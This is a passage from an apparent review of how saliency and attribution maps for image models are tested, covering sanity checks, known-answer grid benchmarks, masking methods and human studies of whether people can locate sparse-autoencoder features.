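Guided backpropagation, which supplies the detail in Guided Grad-CAM, is the best-known method that fails such checks. It differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats each ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input during the forward pass and R the gradient that arrives from the layer above. DeconvNet, an older related method, is included for comparison.

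| Method | Passes R down if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | y > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 |

The first warning came in 2016 from Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks*. According to later researchers, the paper showed that some methods of this family produce much the same map whichever neuron is the target. This is a serious problem for mapping features, because such a map reveals little about which region drives a particular feature.

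Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of class scores. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful map should look like noise. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image for every class.

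The filters that respond to a small piece of the image are random patterns that happen to resemble it a little. If we average many of them, their random differences cancel and the resemblance remains, so the average looks like the piece. The plain gradient adds some of these filters and subtracts others, depending on the signs of the weights above, which produces noise. Guided backpropagation discards the ones with negative weights, so the rest add up to a picture. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. They saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16, where the maps for a tabby cat barely changed when they replaced the top class with randomly chosen ones.

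The argument implies that if the target is the unweighted sum of a great many random features, even the ordinary gradient will look something like the image, because no feature's gradient is subtracted. Trained features aren't random and most groups are small, but a crisp map for a large unweighted group still isn't good evidence that the map shows what those particular features respond to.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into practical tests. In the main one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however many layers were randomised. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which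 the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they took absolute values. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Displaying absolute values, as some of the methods for SAE latents do, removes the signs, which were the part of the map that responded to the randomization.

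When the target is a feature, the weight test has to start randomising at the feature's own layer, or at the SAE's encoder, and work down. Layers above the feature don't affect its map, so starting at the output would leave the map unchanged for many steps and make every method appear to fail. The test with shuffled labels is harder to adapt because channel 12 in one network has no counterpart in another. The map for channel 12 would change even if both networks had learned from correct labels.

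*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same check to a newer model, its transformer HiT, and reports that the class maps changed strongly when the researchers randomised the weights.

The verdict on guided backpropagation is not fully settled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph with one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

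This weakens the case from random weights, but it doesn't answer Mahendran and Vedaldi. Two networks trained for different tasks have different weights throughout. Somebody who maps the ear channel and then the fur channel changes only the target, and that is where guided backpropagation seems to do worst. Kim and colleagues' measurements for class maps on VGG-16 also show how far appearance and influence can diverge. The first column gives how often the highest point of the map lay on the object, with a small margin, and the second is the correlation from the test with 200 random pixels:

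| Method | Highest point on the object | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.869 | −0.017 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.175 |

Guided backpropagation found the object more often than the plain gradient, yet its scores said less about what happened when pixels disappeared.

Passing these checks proves little, because a method that drew random dots would also change completely with every new set of weights. For a group of features, the most useful check is probably to compute a second map for a control group of the same size and similar total activation, insert the top regions of each map, and record both targets. If the ear group's regions restore the control group just as well, the map has located the object rather than the evidence for ears. Two maps may also be alike because both features depend on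 the same region, as with "fur" and "golden", and in that case editing the latents is a better approach.

A map can also change when the class scores barely do. Kim and colleagues altered 100 photographs by at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, so that each map would imitate another photograph's map while VGG-16's class scores stayed nearly the same. In one case, the evidence for a goldfish disappeared from the maps of several methods. Sharing Ratio Decomposition was the most resistant to these alterations. This doesn't prove that the maps were wrong, though, because the features can change even when the class scores stay the same.

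### Grids with known answers

None of these tests has a correct answer to compare with, because nobody knows which pixels a trained network used. Tests on image grids come closer to providing one. In the Grid Pointing Game, researchers join four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, compute the map for one class, and divide the positive attribution inside the cell containing that class by the positive attribution in the whole grid. The score is 1 if all the positive attribution falls in that cell and 0.25 if it is spread evenly over the grid.

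But the network processes the whole grid at once. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score of the first breed, and a map that highlights both would be correct. Rao and colleagues rule this out in their test DiFull, where each cell goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so no other cell can affect its score. Any attribution outside the cell is then an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class. A less strict version, DiPart, separates only the classifiers, so neurons near a cell's border can still receive input from neighbouring cells.

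Rao, Böhle and Schiele first tested two small CNNs in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, and the extension found similar trends in larger ones. With VGG19 and ResNet-152, they computed 2,000 maps per method for each test. Gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, as they should be, because the gradient across a cut connection is zero. Grad-CAM did worse there than on the ordinary grid. It highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could influence the score. This flaw, which we saw with the Labrador's left and right ears, comes from averaging the gradient over all positions.

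On the ordinary grid, the results depended heavily on the layer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were barely better than a uniform map at the pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last few steps of the network. LRP did well at every layer, but only with suitable settings, and its results were highly sensitive to γ, the parameter that favours positive contributions.

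Heavy smoothing also improved the pixel maps. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues blurred maps from integrated gradients with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, and the blurred maps outperformed Grad-CAM at its best layer. It seems that individual pixel scores are mostly noise, but their total over a large area is informative. For a group of features, such a map is therefore probably reliable enough to locate something as large as an animal's head, but not something as small as a whisker.

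These were all class maps in CNNs. The same design would suit feature groups, with one photograph that excites the group and three that don't. An even simpler check in a CNN is whether pixels outside a neuron's theoretical receptive field score zero, as they should, since they can't affect the neuron. A transformer has no such pixels, so one would have to block attention between the photographs.

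### Masks as a check on gradients

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the image, but whether a region drives a group of features is a question about large changes. Covering part of the image measures the effect of a large change directly and doesn't require access to the network's weights. Zhou and colleagues did this for single units, using small patches.

Covering patches is slow for one target. Rao and colleagues slid a 16 × 16 square over their grids in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 3,025 forward passes per image. But each pass produces the new activations of every feature in the network. One can store them and calculate the effect on any group afterwards, whatever its weights and even if the target isn't a sum. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each target, so covering patches could take less compute when there are thousands of groups to map.

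The squares worked well on DiFull because covering a disconnected cell has no effect. RISE did poorly throughout. A pixel outside the right cell gets credit whenever it shares a random mask with pixels inside it, and 1,000 masks were too few to average this out.

A search can replace the fixed squares. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, presents two methods, meaningful perturbations and extremal perturbations, that learn which regions most affect a prediction when edited out. For a group, we could look for a mask m of limited area that keeps the target T as high as possible:

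maximise T(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̃)

Here x is the photograph and x̃ is a blurred copy. We could also search for the smallest mask whose removal brings T close to zero. In the two-ear example with the maximum as the target, the first search needs to keep only one ear, while the second has to remove both. Sliding a square over one ear at a time would find neither ear.

The search tries many masks and keeps the one with the strongest effect, so it may select an odd mask whose shape itself activates the group, much like the black square on the dog's face. Requiring smooth masks reduces this risk, as does testing the finished mask with a different filling from the one used in the search.

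Comparing a gradient map with a mask can show how a group of features depends on a region. If a region has a high gradient but covering it changes nothing, the group is sensitive to small changes there but doesn't rely on the region. If the gradient is near zero but covering the region lowers the target, the response has probably levelled off. If neither method finds anything but removing several regions together stops the group responding, the evidence is redundant, and an accurate map would have to highlight all of those regions.

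## How well do the regions match human judgement?

Researchers test maps against the model by covering patches, and against people in three ways. They measure whether people can predict where a feature will fire in a new photograph, whether a map overlaps the parts of an image that people consider important, or whether seeing the map helps people judge a model correctly.

People may be able to predict where a model's individual features activate even when its class map doesn't match the region they would mark. Someone who has seen what activates the Labrador's ear channel may easily predict that it will respond to another dog's ears. But if the model recognises Labradors mainly by the rugs they lie on, its class map will overlap poorly with the head that the same person would mark. That map would still be useful because it would expose the reliance on rugs.

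Most human studies concern single features or class scores, so their results don't automatically carry over to groups.

### Predicting where a feature fires

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly, with single SAE latents as the targets. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, trained on photographs labelled with classes. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained on large general collections of images and used as a starting point for many tasks.

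Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer of each model. They took 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, and for each photograph chose the three latents that contributed most to the model's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per model. They left out latents that were active on more than 10% of patches, so the results don't cover the most widespread features.

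In each trial, a participant saw an image generated to activate the latent, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The participant then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In a separate task, participants wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people across the two tasks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre), a short version of the study, reports 228 people in the clicking task, or about 40 per model.

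The score for a click depends on the heatmap for the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's mean. The localizability score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the highest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Suppose a latent responds to one small area, so that 80% of pixels fall below the average value (m = 0.8). A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile (p = 0.9) then scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. In a more diffuse heatmap with m = 0.5, the same p would score 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. Random clicks would average 0.5 on the diffuse heatmap but only 0.35 on the compact one, so a score of 0.5 is better than guessing when the feature is compact.

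The reference heatmaps come from RISE, which covers the image with random masks. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with HSIC, which also covers parts of the image. The table gives the median scores as percentages.

| Model | Type | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 3.43 |
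| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 72.2 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 72.4 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 57.8 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 64.9 | 3.68 |

People could usually find the features. With the RISE maps, ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size as ViT-B. The smaller ViT-S did about as well as CLIP and DINOv3.

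The HSIC scores give weaker evidence in favour of supervised models. ViT-B still comes first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both CLIP and DINOv3. SigLIP and DINOv2 still come last. The two orderings have a rank correlation of 0.71, which is not statistically significant with only six models (p = 0.11).

Both methods cover parts of the image, so they could make the same error. They show what makes a latent fire, not where it fires. RISE also did poorly when Rao and colleagues tested it on class maps with known answers. A low score could therefore mean either that the person misunderstood the feature or that the reference map was wrong.

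People might also score well without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues chose latents that mattered to the model's prediction, so many of these latents probably respond to the main object, and clicking on it would often be a good guess. One could check this by showing participants the hints for an unrelated latent and measuring how far their scores fall.

Colin and colleagues ran a control of this kind on an older test, in which participants decide which of two photographs activates a feature. Participants normally see some examples that activate the feature strongly and some that barely activate it. The control replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which should have reduced participants to guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by using the weak examples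 to rule out one of the photographs.

In the main study, people also described features in more similar words when the model had a higher localizability score, with a correlation of 0.82. Their confidence was a poor guide, because they were most confident about DINOv2's features even though their descriptions of them agreed least and their clicks scored lowest with RISE.

Features were easier to find in models with more compact heatmaps (correlation of 0.91 across the six models). Part of this link could be an artefact, because both measures come from RISE heatmaps. But compactness also correlated with the agreement between descriptions (0.82), which doesn't depend on where anybody clicked.

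Models that matched people's coarse judgements of similarity also had higher localizability scores. To test this match, people pick the odd one out of three pictures from different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, and researchers check whether the model's representation gives the same answer. The correlation between agreement and localizability was 0.84 for one large collection of judgements and 0.71 for a second, though the second correlation was not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no significant link with localizability.

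Colin and colleagues found no significant link with task performance either. The correlation was −0.48 for classification accuracy, −0.54 for outlining objects, and 0.12 for deciding which patches belong to the same object. This is weak evidence that performance doesn't matter, because with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The positive results are also fragile with so few models. If we compare the models' ranks on the published scores, the 0.84 correlation for coarse similarity falls to 0.77, which is no longer significant.

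### Overlap with the regions people mark

Most studies of the overlap between model and human regions use class maps. The ClickMe collection of human regions comes from an online game in which players teach a neural network to recognise objects by highlighting the most informative parts of ImageNet photographs. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that different players highlighted very similar regions, and that these regions helped people recognise the objects more than visually striking regions did.

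Linsley and colleagues correlated the players' maps with smoothed gradient maps from image classifiers. At first, the match with people improved as classifiers became more accurate. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to mislead it, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Among classifiers more accurate than that one, the match fell steeply. Linsley and colleagues conclude that these models have learned strategies that differ from people's, and they show a vision transformer's maps highlighting watermarks and backgrounds.

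The attribution method could also account for some of the decline. If gradients are noisier in newer types of network, the overlap would fall even if the models still relied on the same regions as people. Deletion tests on the highlighted backgrounds would help separate the two explanations.

Researchers still use ClickMe, and their results depend on how they compute the model's map. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tests a classifier that takes its input from another pretrained network. The researchers measured how the classifier's output responds to that input, because gradients through that network might have dominated the map.

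Eye movements are another possible standard, but they differ a great deal between people. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, and others described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. Maps of where two people looked correlated at only 0.25 on average in the first task and 0.27 in the second.

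Christian and colleagues compared these maps with the attention weights of four captioning models. These weights are not attribution maps. Models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between two people, while models that used a transformer reached 47% to 74%. Despite their higher overlap with people, the LSTM models did not choose regions in the same way. They spread their attention widely over the image and shifted it less between the two tasks than people shifted their gaze.

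In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asked 33 participants to judge seven types of map. The maps explained how well CLIP matched an artwork with a text such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary", rather than an internal feature or a group of features. For each of seven artworks and two texts per artwork, participants marked the relevant region, then ranked the types of map by how well each matched it.

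On average, participants ranked CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM highest, and Grad-CAM and two of its variants near the bottom. CLIP Surgery also did best when Schneider compared boxes around the highlighted regions with labelled boxes in two collections of artworks. Its boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.3 in 52% of cases in one collection and 29% in the other, compared with 27% and 14% for Grad-CAM.

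These comparisons mix differences between methods with differences between models. LeGrad ran on a transformer version of CLIP, while the other six methods used a CNN version. CLIP Surgery changes some of CLIP's computations before it produces a map, so people may prefer its maps even if they are inaccurate for the original CLIP. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best of the seven maps was good.

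Participants agreed more about some texts than others. Schneider measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was 0.83 for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* and 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, but low for the text "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres.

The regions people mark can also be wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked two other mourners as the Virgin Mary. A map that highlighted only the Virgin Mary would have overlapped less with their regions than a map that highlighted those mourners.

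### Helping people judge a model

Researchers can most easily test whether a map helps people when the right answer is known. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the photograph. They showed people explanations for photographs with this border and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. Each participant saw one of five types of explanation, with 25 participants per type.

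| Explanation | Said yes when the border had an influence | Said no when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP, which limits a class map to chosen channels, than with any of the other four types of explanation. With Grad-CAM, they noticed most of the cases where the border had an influence, but they also reported an influence in almost half of the cases where it had none.

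Participants nevertheless rated CRP the least clear of the five explanations, and integrated gradients and LRP the clearest. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, yet they were the most confident in their answers, at about 77% compared with 76% for CRP. People's opinions of a map are therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them.

The CRP group saw example photographs for each channel as well as the maps, so we can't tell how much the maps contributed. Participants also knew they were looking for a border, and noticing an unexpected problem would be harder.

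Fel and colleagues measured the contribution of maps separately in their study of CRAFT. Participants studied photographs together with a classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for new photographs. Some saw only CRAFT's concepts, which are weighted mixes of channels. Others also saw an attribution map for each concept. There were three tasks: spotting a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a classifier tells leaves apart, and understanding why a classifier confuses two kinds of fox. These are the average accuracies over three sessions:

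| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Concepts only | Concepts and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

Adding the maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points for the biased classifier but by only 1.5 points for the leaves. For the foxes, people did worse with any of these explanations than with none. The maps seem to help most when the model relies on something that is easy to see once somebody points it out.

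*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by the lead researcher on CRAFT, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary attribution maps. Fel found them good enough for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel's two explanations are that a map shows where the important evidence is but not what the model detects there, and that the models may reason too differently from people.

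### Has anyone shown people a group's region?

The CRAFT study seems to come closest to testing whether a group's regions match human judgement. Its concepts are feature groups, so participants saw the regions of groups, but they used the maps to predict the classifier's answers. They didn't have to find a group's region in a new photograph or say whether it matched their idea of the concept. The study also didn't compare a group's map with separate maps for its members. We know of no experiment that does any of these things for a chosen feature group.

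An earlier study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people can recognise what a feature group responds to. It compared single neurons with feature groups, which were directions that CRAFT found in the same layers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting photographs, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. The study recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392.

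In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer from the subject of the photographs. If all the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, for example, they could rule out a new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the neuron responded to. The second and third experiments reduced this problem by choosing contrasting photographs from similar categories.

| Experiment | Single neurons | Directions |
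|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. Directions were also easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. The directions affected the models' answers at least as much as the neurons did, so Colin and colleagues had not made the task easier merely by picking patterns that the models ignore.

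With directions, people scored significantly higher for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand, but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They measured how concentrated each direction's weights were on a few neurons, on a scale from 0 for evenly spread weights to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more neurons, and testing single neurons puts it at a disadvantage.

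This is the best human evidence that groups are easier to understand than single neurons, but participants compared whole photographs, so they might have known that a direction responds to trams without knowing whether it responds to the windows, the wheels or the rails. Some probably also answered by elimination, as in the later control experiment, though this should have helped with both neurons and directions.

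In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) scored each feature map by how much it helped a model reproduce people's judgements of which images are similar. For each image, they then made a heatmap of the areas that correspond to the group of higher-scoring maps. The heatmaps resembled the output of a model that predicts where people look. This is encouraging, but the comparison was with a model's predictions, not with people's own opinions of the regions.

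The results for single latents suggest that groups could be harder to locate, because people found compact features easiest and a group can cover a large area. The ear, snout and fur channels, for example, together cover the whole Labrador and the rug. But people may recognise "dog" more readily than one particular kind of ear. Researchers could settle this with few changes to the clicking test, by showing some participants the hints for a group and others the hints for one of its members, then scoring each click against the map for the matching target.

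### Agreement and faithfulness

A map is faithful if it highlights what actually drives the target. Its overlap with people's regions depends both on whether it is faithful and on whether the model uses the same evidence as people. Suppose that people mark the Labrador's head, and we compare a faithful map with one that simply traces the main object:

| The model relies on | Faithful map | Map that traces the main object |
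|---|---|---|
| The head | Highlights the head and agrees with people | Highlights the dog and partly agrees |
| The rug | Highlights the rug and disagrees | Highlights the dog and partly agrees |

If the model relies on the rug, the unfaithful map overlaps more with the region people marked. Choosing an attribution method by its agreement with people therefore favours methods that trace objects, such as guided backpropagation. It also hides the cases where the model does something unexpected, which is when people most need an explanation.

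Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, describe a similar risk for numerical tests. People may decide that a test is bad because its result contradicts their intuition. If researchers discarded tests for this reason, only those that confirmed their expectations would remain.

The localizability score has the same limitation, because it measures whether people can guess the reference map. If RISE wrongly highlighted the main object for every latent, people could learn this from the nine example heatmaps and get high scores. People may also be able to locate a model's features without relying on the same regions as the model. Across the six transformers, Colin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the localizability score and how well the regions important to the model matched those that people use.

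Training can also create agreement. Linsley and colleagues describe Harmonization, which trains a classifier to make its attribution maps resemble the ClickMe maps. The overlap after training is poor evidence that the classifier uses the same features as people, because training rewarded that overlap. Effects that the training did not reward are more convincing. Harmonized models reacted more like people to images altered to mislead them, and they better predicted how neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond. Fel reports that their accuracy also improved.

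When a map and a person disagree about which region matters to the model, we can test both by covering the region the person marked, then the region the map highlights, and recording the target each time. If covering the Labrador's head barely changes the class score but covering the rug halves it, the map is right about the model.

Switching off channels is another way to check. In the photograph of a safe where the class map highlighted a watermark, most people would presumably have marked the safe. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark region, one by one, and recorded the model's confidence. They concluded that the watermark helped the model recognise the safe but wasn't necessary. The disagreement between the map and human judgement revealed part of the model's strategy, but the map alone would have made the watermark seem more important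 than it was.

Sometimes the model may have no clear strategy to find. In Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, a thief hangs on either side of Christ. For the text "thief", two of the methods in Schneider's study weakly highlighted both men, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider suggests that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief, in which case no attribution method could produce a clear region. But unreliable methods could also produce inconsistent maps, and asking more people to rank the maps wouldn't show which explanation is correct.
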